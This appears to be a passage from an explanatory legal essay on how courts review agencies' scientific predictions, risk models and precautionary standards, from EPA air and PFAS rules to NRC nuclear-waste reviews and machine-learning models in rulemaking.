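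Judge Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, said that courts give EPA "an extreme degree of deference" when it evaluates scientific data within its expertise. He still checked whether EPA had considered the relevant factors and explained its conclusions. The challengers did not claim that EPA had missed an important study, and the court had several times approved setting a limit just below the lowest average. Ginsburg wrote that the record might also support limits other than 9, and that choosing one "entails the exercise of judgment in the face of scientific uncertainty".

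The industry's best argument was for a limit of 10. An area complies only if its highest monitor reading is within the limit, and most residents breathe cleaner air than that reading indicates. EPA's own analysis suggested that a limit 15% to 18% above the 9.3 average, or about 11, would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. EPA answered that it also wanted to protect people who live where the air is worst. The judges accepted this, and they could hardly have rejected it without deciding for themselves whom a margin of safety should protect.

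In November 2025, before the ruling, EPA under a new administration asked the court to cancel the rule, partly because the agency's previous leaders had ignored cost. The court refused because *Whitman* forbids EPA to consider cost. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* points out that if the court had canceled the rule, EPA would have avoided a new rulemaking, in which it would have had to explain why a weaker limit protects health.

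In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the same court sent back an earlier particle limit of 15 because EPA had not adequately explained why it was strict enough, especially for children and other vulnerable people. A precautionary mandate therefore makes a strict rule easier to defend and a lenient one harder. But it does not require EPA to choose the strictest limit the evidence could support. The judges in 2026 did not rule on whether the decision to stay at 12 had been lawful.

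On 28 August, twenty-five states and several business groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026). The states ask whether EPA had to do a fuller review before changing the limit early, and whether it could consider cost when deciding to do so. They do not ask the justices to re-examine the studies.

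### Forever chemicals

In the second ruling of 2026, on 18 August, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up such substances. People call the two "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. The law lets EPA list a substance if releasing it "may present substantial danger". Writing for the court, Millett (2026) described studies that link the two chemicals to cancer and developmental delays in people.

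Holland & Knight (2026) explained that trade associations had argued, in effect, that "may" should mean "will". The court replied that Congress presumably knew that scientists deal in probabilities. It wrote that demanding certainty about what every individual release would do would "legislatively paralyze" the law. Jaffe (2026) quotes this passage, which relies on *Ethyl*, in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*. He also notes that the panel included Judge Rao, whom he considers perhaps the most prominent anti-regulatory appellate judge below the Supreme Court.

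The challengers did not dispute the danger of these two chemicals, so Jaffe slightly overstates the opinion in calling it an "unqualified affirmation" of EPA's power to act under uncertainty. According to a case summary by OConnell (2026), they objected that EPA's reading had no "fixed boundaries" and would let it list other substances on a mere possibility of harm. Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS Under CERCLA* (2026) reports that the court answered that "substantial danger" has "real bite". Lowenstein Sandler's *D.C. Circuit Affirms PFOA and PFOS Hazardous Substance Designation Under CERCLA* adds that the court declined to say where the limits lie. A case about a chemical with less evidence of harm in the record would test those limits.

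### Precaution in Europe

European Union law states the minimum more explicitly. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern.

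Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). The EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may take a preventive measure before a risk is fully proved, but only if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the finding of risk. The measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The court also said that authorities may not insist on zero risk, because no product could meet that test.

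The Council could depart from its committee's opinion, but only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. It could give such reasons partly because a new Danish experiment had shown resistance passing between bacteria in live rats. Scientists had observed the mechanism, though they could not say how often it would harm a patient. American courts have not adopted the *Pfizer* test, but the "serious and real" danger standard in the forever-chemicals case seems to require something similar.

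### Does precaution have a stopping point?

Critics usually object that precautionary laws give an agency no reason to stop tightening limits. If a pollutant does some harm at every level, a lower limit is always safer. The limit on fine particles has fallen from 15 to 12 to 9 since 1997. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that with each step down, the science becomes less certain and compliance more expensive.

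For particles, the available studies give EPA a stopping point. EPA set the limit just below the lowest average at which a key study had found harm, and it had no comparable basis for going to 5. But as the air gets cleaner, researchers can study people who breathe less pollution, and if they still find harm, the same method will produce a lower limit. That is reasonable if the harm is real, but as the courts now read the Act, EPA cannot stop because of cost. Congress could change that, and the Supreme Court could at least loosen the rule for early revisions if it takes the states' case.

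Another version of the objection is that someone could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough catastrophe. If danger is probability multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people is as bad as the certain death of ten. *Ethyl* sets no minimum probability that would rule this out, but the requirement of evidence protects against it. Under *Pfizer*, which states that requirement most clearly, there must be scientific support for the claim that the harm can happen at all, however bad it would be.

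How much support an agency needs is uncertain, because all these agencies had a good deal. Lead had poisoned people at high doses, vinyl chloride had killed factory workers, and researchers had found illness among people who breathed fine particles. Even in *Pfizer*, where the harm to patients was mostly a forecast, scientists had seen resistance spread in an animal. The courts let agencies extrapolate generously from observed harm or mechanisms, and no court had to decide whether theory alone would be enough.

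## How do courts review predictions that nobody can yet test?

Spent nuclear fuel remains radioactive for thousands of years, so nobody alive can check a forecast that it will stay where engineers bury it. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, assumed that buried waste would never escape. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the NRC's use of that assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Court wrote that a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", and government lawyers have relied on that sentence ever since.

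This case and the later ones in this line arose under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). NEPA requires an agency to study and disclose the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but does not require the agency to choose the safest option. The agency therefore only has to show a court that it took the risk seriously. OSHA must show more than that to justify a workplace limit. OSHA also usually predicted harm that industry doubted, whereas the NRC predicted safety, and states and environmental groups doubted its prediction.

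### A zero in Table S-3

Reactors in different places produce much the same waste, and the NRC's predecessor did not want to argue about it again for every licence. In 1974 it adopted Table S-3, which listed the resources needed to fuel a typical reactor for a year and the resulting pollution. Licensing boards had to use these figures. The table had no figure for the long-term effects of buried waste, because officials expected engineers to find a way to isolate it.

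The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued. Judge Bazelon, who wanted courts to concentrate on procedure, ruled for it in 1976 because he thought the agency's procedures were inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee*. By then the NRC had rewritten the table and stated explicitly in it that buried waste would have no effect on the environment.

In the final 1979 version, the NRC kept the zero but admitted that the figure was uncertain, because water might get into a repository, dissolve the waste and carry it out. The NRC still thought that the waste would probably stay contained in a repository built in bedded salt, which tends to close up again after some kinds of damage. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable".

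NRC staff had tried to work out how such a repository might fail. They estimated that a meteor large enough to damage it would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a geological fault would break through a repository in a particular New Mexico basin about once in 25 billion years. They also traced where contaminated water would flow after a failure, and concluded that all but the most improbable events would do little harm. They conceded that nobody could rigorously verify such estimates.

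Bazelon struck down the rule again in 1982. He reasoned that because licensing boards had to use the zero, the uncertainty could never count against any reactor, however close the decision. The Supreme Court reversed him without dissent. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) points out that this was the second time the justices had overturned his court on the same table.

### How the NRC earned its deference

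Justice O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must factor every significant environmental risk into its decisions. But she thought the NRC could evaluate this risk once for all reactors, since their waste would end up in a common repository. She still had to decide whether the NRC had been arbitrary in concluding that the uncertainty was too small to change the outcome for any single licence.

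She relied heavily on the NRC's candour. In its published explanation, the NRC named the ways a repository might fail and referred readers to staff studies with more detail. She also stressed that the NRC was using the zero for a narrow purpose. It was not choosing a disposal method or site, and it was considering in a separate proceeding whether anyone could dispose of nuclear waste safely.

The NRC had also offset the zero with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the table. It assumed that the canisters would corrode before anyone sealed the repository, and that all the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape. It overestimated how much fuel a reactor uses and underestimated how well filters work. It could therefore say that the table as a whole probably overstated the harm, even if the zero was too optimistic.

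The sentence about the frontiers of science came after these points, and the Court did not need to rely on it much. Nobody seriously disputed the NRC's forecast; the NRDC objected to how the NRC used it. O'Connor cited two passages from *Benzene* as authority, and in one of them Stevens had allowed OSHA only "some leeway". *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science* (Elliott, 2021) quotes that phrase and argues that later courts took a casual remark out of context.

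Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, disliked the table. He wrote that the NRC should directly confront whether to license any reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved, rather than obscure its answer with numbers. The justices still cited him in support of the rule, because he also found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would change a licensing decision. But his objection identified a real weakness, because if the zero is acceptable on the grounds that another proceeding will deal with the problem, the agency has to deal with it there.

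### A repository "when necessary"

In that other proceeding, the NRC found in 1984 that a repository would be available by 2007–2009. In 1990 it moved the date to 2025. By 2010 the government had abandoned twenty years of work on a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the NRC stopped naming a date, saying only that a repository would be available "when necessary". It also concluded that plants could safely keep spent fuel on site for 60 years after their licences expired, twice as long as it had found before.

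Several states, an Indian community and environmental groups challenged both findings and won in the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). Judge Sentelle shared their doubts that the government could ever build a repository, but he ruled against the NRC on a different ground, that it had never examined what would happen if no repository opened. The NRC had found only "reasonable assurance" of success, which leaves a chance of failure too large to ignore. An agency may skip examining an event's consequences only if the chance of the event is effectively zero.

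The NRC answered that Table S-3 already covered the effects of waste. Sentelle replied that the NRC had assumed a repository would exist when it drew up the table. The NRC's answer was also partly circular, because in 1983 it had defended the table partly by pointing to this proceeding.

Sentelle found similar gaps in the NRC's work on storage at the plants. The NRC had reasoned that past leaks from cooling pools did negligible harm to health, but those leaks might have been harmless because of local conditions or luck. It had also found fires in the pools very unlikely without considering how bad one would be. Sentelle quoted "most deferential" from *Baltimore Gas* but held that the NRC's analysis was not thorough enough to merit deference.

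The NRC started over with a full environmental impact statement, which considered what would happen if the fuel stayed in storage indefinitely. Its opponents sued again, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), another opinion by Sentelle. The NRDC complained that the NRC had described the chance of having no repository in words instead of calculating it. Sentelle rejected the complaint because the NRC's regulations allow verbal descriptions of factors the agency cannot quantify, and the NRDC had not suggested a better method. He wrote that the analysis had to be thorough but not perfect, and he accepted earthquake data that covered only about 70% of reactor sites and accident estimates that the NRC admitted were not the worst case.

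The NRC's boldest assumption in the new study was that someone will guard and maintain the fuel forever and replace its storage casks every hundred years. It acknowledged that a breakdown of this control would be "catastrophic" but called the chance "remote", partly because the storage sites are highly visible and the government is unlikely to abandon them. A few decades of experience cannot establish that the chance will stay remote for thousands of years. Sentelle still accepted the assumption in a single paragraph, although in 2012 he had refused to assume that pools would not leak just because the NRC was "on duty". The main difference seems to be that the NRC had now named the disaster and explained why it thought it unlikely, though being more candid hardly made its forecast more reliable.

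### Terrorism and unknown odds

The NRC went further on terrorism, leaving it out of its environmental reviews altogether. The group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace wanted it to study an attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The NRC refused on principle. It said an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, and that an analysis would probably be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. It also said that NEPA does not require a study of the worst case, and that a public process is the wrong place to discuss security.

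The Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC in 2006. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the judges treated whether NEPA covers terrorism as mainly a legal question, so they gave the NRC less deference than they would have on a technical one. They held that none of the four reasons justified a blanket refusal. In their view, an agency can study what an attack would do without knowing exactly how likely it is. The NRC had also tightened security at nuclear sites after September 2001, so it evidently did not regard the danger as negligible. The plant's owner asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Department of Justice opposed review in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, and the Court declined to hear it.

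Before the NRC renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for another twenty years, New Jersey similarly asked it to study an attack by aircraft. The state lost in the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). Judge Roth held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the agency's decision, and that renewing a licence has no such link to a terrorist attack. She took this test from a Supreme Court case in which neighbours of Three Mile Island feared the plant's restart after an accident. The Ninth Circuit had thought that case irrelevant because it concerned the psychological harm of fearing an accident, not the harm of an accident itself. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the Third Circuit's reasoning "troubling" and criticised the court for not considering NEPA's purpose.

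The two courts disagreed about causation more than about unknown odds. Roth also ruled against New Jersey on the separate ground that the NRC had already considered sabotage in a general study of licence renewals. In that study, the NRC said that it could not accurately quantify the threat, but expected sabotage to do no more damage than a severe accident, which it had analysed. New Jersey offered no evidence to the contrary. So here too, the NRC had looked at the consequences of an event whose probability it could not calculate.

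The Ninth Circuit's rule has so far produced more analysis but not different decisions. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon, and the court ruled against the challengers in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), about a Navy site in downtown San Diego, the court said that the Navy had to address terrorism and found that it had done so adequately.

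### A collider and a railway

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the Department of Energy to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva partly funded by the United States. They feared that it might create small black holes or exotic particles that would destroy the Earth, and they argued that NEPA required an environmental impact statement. Two courts ruled against them without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The trial judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small to make the collider a major federal action. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing. It reasoned that a speculative fear is not an injury, and that a better study by the American government would not have removed the danger because that government did not control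 the collider.

Judges are more likely to examine a speculative danger when an agency has acted on it than when it has dismissed it, because a company that must pay for a precaution can show standing far more easily than people who fear an unprecedented disaster.

The Supreme Court returned to environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). After an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, partly because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, who had sat on the panel that upheld the NRC's study in 2016, wrote for five of them. He held that the board did not have to study the effects of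 separate projects, and that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its study. A flaw in the study does not by itself justify cancelling an approval, unless it might have changed the decision.

Kavanaugh quoted the phrase "most deferential" from *Baltimore Gas* and presented it as settled administrative law, not as a special rule for nuclear waste. He also relied on the Three Mile Island case, which probably strengthens the Third Circuit's position on terrorism. The 2012 ruling on nuclear waste is less vulnerable to his reasoning, because a reactor's own spent fuel is not a separate project. But a court that found the same gaps today might be less willing to cancel the rule.

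### Do courts practise "super deference"?

Critics call the approach in that sentence from *Baltimore Gas* "super deference". One of the best-known criticisms is *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review* (2011) by Emily Hammond Meazell, a law professor. She argued that judges should work through an agency's science under the ordinary test, rather than a specially lenient one, and translate it into terms the public can follow. In the later *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, she argues that hard-look review makes the best use of the strengths of both courts and agencies.

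Scholars disagree about whether super deference describes what judges do. Scoville (2022) treats it as the standard courts apply to science, and argues that it lets agencies disguise political decisions. Fisher et al. (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, think the standard account is "crumbling" under closer examination. They add that Meazell herself eventually gave up trying to explain what courts do in these cases and turned to what they ought to do.

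The nuclear waste cases support the sceptics in one respect. The same judge on the same court applied the same deferential standard in 2012 and 2016 and reached opposite results, so nobody could have predicted the outcomes from the standard alone. Decisions outside NEPA vary even more. In the same year as *Baltimore Gas*, the Fifth Circuit in *Gulf South* rejected the Consumer Product Safety Commission's cancer estimate for foam insulation, although nobody could directly test that prediction either. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to EPA on fine particles, while the Fifth Circuit deferred very little on methylene chloride.

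The nuclear cases better fit a different pattern, in which judges were strict about whether the agency had examined a risk at all but lenient about what it concluded. *Serial Litigation in Administrative Law* (Metzger, 2012) reviews another article by Meazell, on disputes that repeatedly return to court. That article showed that courts often become deferential once an agency responds directly to their objections. Metzger suspected that both sides were often compromising to end the litigation. Either explanation would fit the NRC's defeat in 2012 and its victory four years later.

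So Meazell's criticism applies mainly to the lenient stage. Sentelle's brief treatment of the assumption that someone will guard spent fuel for ever is a good example of what she objected to. He reports that the NRC considered the risk remote, but doesn't explain how anyone could know that.

The deferential rule is also less well tested than its fame suggests, because the agency's opponents in these cases seldom offered a rival forecast. In 1983 the NRDC did not challenge the NRC's prediction about salt repositories, and in 2016 it suggested no better way to estimate the chance of having no repository. New Jersey had no evidence that an aircraft attack would be worse than a severe accident. An industry fighting a costly rule would probably bring its own experts and models, as the foam manufacturers did in *Gulf South*. A judge would then have to decide whether being "most deferential" means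 accepting the agency's prediction outright or only after the agency has explained why the competing one is wrong.

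## Which models and assumptions do courts accept, and must policy choices be admitted?

Agencies can seldom measure the harm a rule would prevent, so they estimate it with a model that depends partly on untested assumptions. Courts accept most of these models. But between 1994 and 2007 the D.C. Circuit rejected several because the agency had not disclosed its method, had applied the model to something it did not fit, or had kept using the model after better evidence appeared. When the evidence fits two models equally well, the agency may choose either, but it is less clear whether the agency must admit that it is making a choice.

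### How agencies build a risk estimate

Agencies usually estimate the risk from a chemical in four steps, which the National Research Council set out in 1983. They ask whether the chemical can cause harm (the hazard), how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in (the exposure). They then combine the answers into an estimate of how many people will fall ill, and describe its uncertainty.

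Data are often lacking at the second step. Suppose 10% of rats develop tumours after breathing a chemical at 100 ppm, and people breathe it at 0.1 ppm, a thousand times less. If risk falls in proportion to dose (a straight-line model), the risk to people is 10% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the body can repair the damage from doses below, say, 1 ppm (a threshold model), the risk is zero. For a million people exposed over their lifetimes, the straight-line model predicts 100 cancers and the threshold model predicts none.

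Another animal experiment would hardly help. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 rats for a 95% chance of seeing even one extra tumour, and many more to distinguish it from the tumours that rats develop anyway. Studies of how the chemical acts on cells sometimes settle the question. When they don't, the agency relies on a default assumption. EPA's default for carcinogens is the straight-line model, in which any dose carries some risk. If the agency uses that model and it is wrong, companies pay to prevent cancers that would never have happened. If the agency uses the threshold model and it is wrong, people die of cancers caused by doses the agency treated as safe. An agency that prefers one of these errors to the other is making a policy choice.

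### The eleventh hour of driving

In 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck drivers' hours, raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the rule in 2004 because the agency had ignored drivers' health. The judges also criticised the agency's crash model, which treated ten hours of driving as no more tiring than ten hours of rest. FMCSA added the effect of driving time to the model and issued almost the same rule in 2005, but lost again in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (Garland, 2007).

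The agency had taken its new figures from a database of more than 50,000 truck accidents. Among fatal crashes in the tenth hour of driving, 4.4% involved a tired driver. The share was 9.6% in the eleventh hour and 25% in the thirteenth hour and later. FMCSA drew a smooth curve through these figures, but it plotted the 25% at hour 17 instead of hour 13, which flattened the curve and lowered the estimate for hour 11. In the finished model, the risk factor for the eleventh hour was only 30% higher than for the tenth, although the share in the crash data had more than doubled.

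FMCSA first described the curve when it published the final rule, so nobody could criticise it during the comment period. Garland held that an agency must disclose the technical basis of a rule in time for people to comment on it. FMCSA argued that everyone knew from the 2004 ruling to expect a revised model, but commenters could not have guessed how the model would calculate the effect of driving time.

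A challenger must also show that the secrecy mattered by explaining what it would have said and why its objection was credible. The consumer group Public Citizen redrew the curve with the last point at hour 13, which put the risk in the eleventh hour close to the figure in the crash data.

FMCSA may have had a good reason for using hour 17. Its lawyer told the judges that drivers who crashed after more than twelve hours of driving had been driving for about 17 hours on average. But the agency had not put that calculation in the record, and under *Chenery*, Garland could not uphold the rule for a reason the lawyer supplied later. He did not decide whether the curve was right.

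The ruling seems to have changed FMCSA's explanation more than drivers' hours. The D.C. Circuit later described the agency's failings as "two technical shortcomings", and Public Citizen (2012) complained in a brief that the rule then in force was still "very similar" to the earlier ones.

The duty to disclose technical studies is also open to challenge, and the Supreme Court could abolish it. The APA requires only that a notice give the substance of a proposed rule or describe the issues involved, and judges inferred the duty to disclose studies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, argued in a 2008 case about radio interference that the duty has no basis in the Act's text and conflicts with *Vermont Yankee*, which forbids courts to invent procedures.

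### A gas model for a solid

EPA had to decide which of 189 hazardous air pollutants posed a high risk even in small quantities. In a two-year study, MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, had damaged rats' noses. EPA calculated from the study that people could safely breathe 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre for 70 years. It then used a computer model to estimate the concentration of a pollutant in the air near a typical plant that emitted ten tons of it a year. The result was 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre, about 100 times the safe level for MDI. EPA's cut-off was ten times the safe level, so it classified MDI as high-risk.

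In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), Judge Ginsburg cancelled EPA's listing of the pollutant MDI "for want of a rational relationship between the model and the molecule". EPA's model assumed that the pollutant was a gas at 20°C and left the plant through a ten-metre chimney. MDI is still a solid at 37°C, and it usually spreads through the air as fine particles. EPA replied that plants probably released it at higher temperatures, but had no evidence for this.

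Ginsburg was otherwise fairly generous to EPA. He wrote that models are necessarily simplified and that EPA need not justify its model again for every chemical. The association objected that MDI leaked from many points around a plant, not from one chimney. He rejected the objection because the association had offered no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect.

But he said that courts should review an agency's use of a model more closely when the agency applies it rigidly. EPA had planned to check its results against actual emissions but dropped the check, so it dismissed as irrelevant the industry's evidence that no plant emitted more than ten tons of MDI a year. The listing also failed at the hazard step, because EPA had said it would list pollutants only for serious effects such as cancer, and nasal irritation was not comparable.

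Two years later, in *Huls America v. Browner*, the same court let EPA use tests of a chemical called IPDI in aerosol form to judge how toxic its vapour was, despite the apparent mismatch. The Environmental Law Reporter (1996) explains that the judges deferred because researchers could measure IPDI's toxicity only at the higher concentrations an aerosol allows. EPA had no better data, whereas in the MDI case it had disregarded basic facts about the chemical.

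### When the facts contradict the model

A model can generally suit its subject and still make a plainly wrong prediction. To set pollution limits, EPA forecast how much fuel each state's power plants would burn in 2007. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (2001) let EPA use its own model of the electricity industry instead of the states' forecasts, even though those forecasts might be right.

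But EPA had taken the model's growth rates for 2001–2010 and applied them to 1996–2007. By 1998, plants in Michigan and West Virginia were burning more fuel than EPA had forecast for 2007. EPA answered that fuel use fluctuates from year to year and that the errors would even out across the region. Neither point explained why it expected those two states to burn less in 2007 than in 1998. EPA also had growth rates for 1996–2001, which it had used to estimate the rule's costs. The court told EPA to explain its choice of growth rates, and EPA published a response in 2002.

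In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 1998), EPA admitted that its model was wrong and kept using it. The case concerned spent potliner, the worn-out lining of aluminium smelting pots, which contains cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. Companies had to treat this waste before burying it, and EPA checked the treatment with its model, a laboratory test that imitates how chemicals seep out of waste in a municipal landfill. The D.C. Circuit had already accepted the test for general use but had found no evidence that it suited mineral wastes (Environmental Law Reporter, *Edison Elec. Inst. v. EPA*).

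Reynolds Metals, which treated most of the country's potliner, buried the residue in a landfill that held nothing else. With no other rubbish to dilute the residue, the water in the landfill stayed strongly alkaline and dissolved far more fluoride and arsenic than the test had predicted. The treated waste passed the test, but water from the landfill contained 2,228 milligrams of fluoride per litre, against a limit of 48. EPA conceded that the test was "not a good model" for these conditions but did not explain why the test should stay in force.

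EPA learned of the landfill results only after issuing the standard, and it argued that the court should ignore them. Randolph disagreed, because EPA had published the results and reconsidered the standard in light of them. He struck down both the standard and the ban on burying untreated potliner. If the ban had stayed in place, smelters would have had no lawful way to dispose of the waste and might have had to close. The ruling that the test was too lenient therefore removed the federal rule on potliner, although Randolph offered EPA time to write a temporary one.

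Better evidence can also displace a default assumption. Chlorine makes drinking water safe but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. EPA had assumed that any dose carries some risk and proposed a health goal of zero. Then a panel of experts concluded that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells, which makes the surviving cells multiply to replace them, and that low doses are unlikely to do this. EPA agreed in 1998 and calculated that a goal of 600 parts per billion would protect people from cancer, with a thousandfold safety margin. It proposed 300 to protect the liver as well. But its final rule returned to zero, because EPA wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning that goal and could not do so before a statutory deadline.

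The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to use the "best available" science. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A* (Williams, 2000), the D.C. Circuit held that this meant the best evidence at the time of the decision, since later research might always overturn it. EPA was still unsure how much chloroform people get from sources other than drinking water, and its lawyer conceded that the science supported a goal somewhere between 70 and 300. Williams thought this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, but not zero.

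The industry in *Chlorine Chemistry* accepted the straight-line default for the purposes of the case, and the court did not question it. An agency can still use the default for a chemical whose mechanism nobody understands. But once the agency accepts evidence that the default is wrong for a particular chemical, it needs a legal reason to keep using the default for that chemical.

### The science charade

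Where no such evidence exists, an agency could say openly that it chose the straight line as a matter of policy. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies often present the choice as a scientific finding instead. She blamed much of this on the courts, because judges defer to scientific expertise and are more suspicious of policy choices. An agency that wants its rule to survive therefore has good reason to hide the policy in technical detail. The public then argues about rat studies, although the underlying disagreement is over how much to spend to avoid a possible cancer.

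OSHA's experience with benzene supports her argument. Its first rule rested on an openly stated policy and lost in court, but the same limit survived once OSHA backed it with a rough calculation. Even if OSHA calculated the risk in good faith, an agency watching the case could easily have concluded that a shaky estimate is safer in court than an honest statement of policy.

In other cases, candour helped the agency. Judge McGowan in *Hodgson* asked OSHA only to admit and explain its policy choice on asbestos, and the justices in *Baltimore Gas* credited the NRC for being open about uncertainty. In both cases, the law left the agency room to choose and the evidence did not settle the question.

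Neither condition held in *Chlorine Chemistry*. EPA's lawyers called the goal of zero an "interim risk management decision", openly admitting that it was a policy choice. Williams dismissed this as one of several "semantic somersaults", because Congress had required the best available science and EPA had already said what that science showed. So an agency may use an openly stated policy to fill a gap in the evidence, but not to override its own findings.

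Court cases are a poor measure of how often agencies disguise policy choices as science. If the disguise works, judges defer to the choice as science, and the published opinion looks like any other win for the agency. Some agencies have won after openly admitting their policy choices, which shows that courts can accept such admissions but not that agencies believe they will.

### False reasons

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court had evidence that an agency had given a reason it did not believe. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request.

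The Census Bureau's experts had told the Commerce Secretary that a citizenship question would make some households less likely to respond and that existing government records would give better data. Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices thought the Secretary could reasonably weigh that evidence as he did. But a different majority of five, again including Roberts, sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived. Roberts accepted that officials may have unstated political motives, as long as the reason they give is genuine.

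Most science charades would probably survive this test. An EPA official who attributes the choice of a straight line to the science may sincerely believe it, and may be right that the science does not rule it out. Judges rarely look behind an agency's explanation, and in the census case they did so only after unusually clear evidence emerged. (In 2009 a trial court found similar political interference in the Food and Drug Administration's handling of the Plan B contraceptive.) A false reason can therefore seriously endanger a rule if someone can prove it false, but the census decision gives agencies little extra incentive to label their assumptions as policy.

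### The "gold standard" order

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that requires some of the openness Wagner wanted. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings, including a model's source code where appropriate. They must also describe the uncertainties and how these carry through their calculations. If the order had applied in 2005, FMCSA would have had to publish its curve whatever the APA requires, though not necessarily before the comment period closed.

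But the order also tells agencies not to rely on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires it or they are otherwise relevant to the decision. One of its examples is a federal forecast for the North Atlantic right whale that used assumptions the agency admitted were pessimistic and threatened Maine's lobster fishery. The D.C. Circuit had rejected that approach in 2023 because the Endangered Species Act did not tell the agency to give whales the benefit of the doubt, and the order discourages it at agencies generally. An official applying the order could abandon a cautious default simply because it is cautious, without any new evidence, whereas in the chloroform case evidence about the chemical displaced the default.

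Many scientists objected that the order puts political appointees in charge of enforcing it, and so lets them overrule staff scientists in the name of rigour. That could produce another charade, in which officials claim that a study fails a scientific standard when they really object to the regulation it would support.

The order says it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company cannot overturn a rule just by showing that the agency violated the order. A challenger can still quote the order to support an ordinary claim that an agency hid its model or ignored uncertainty. The order is less help against rules issued under laws such as the Clean Air Act, since it cannot repeal a margin of safety that Congress required.

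### Models that nobody can explain

Agencies have begun to use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data without anyone specifying them in advance. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the Harvard Law Review, examines whether rules based on such models could survive arbitrary-and-capricious review. In one hypothetical, the Securities and Exchange Commission uses a model to identify a risky kind of securities lending, then confirms the pattern from its own enforcement records. The Commission can defend the resulting rule without mentioning the model, so a court can review it like any other rule.

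In a harder example, the Food and Drug Administration trains a model on reports of side effects, and the model predicts that drugs with a particular combination of ingredients, chemical structure and method of delivery will harm children. Nobody at the agency can say why, and past records do not confirm it, but the model has done well in tests. The agency therefore requires extra testing for all such drugs.

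The note deals only with whether the rule is reasonable, but Garland's reasoning about disclosure should apply too. He required FMCSA to publish its method because the model was central to the rule, and a machine-learning model would be just as central, however new the technology. The agency could publish the training data, design and error rates so that outside experts could run their own tests.

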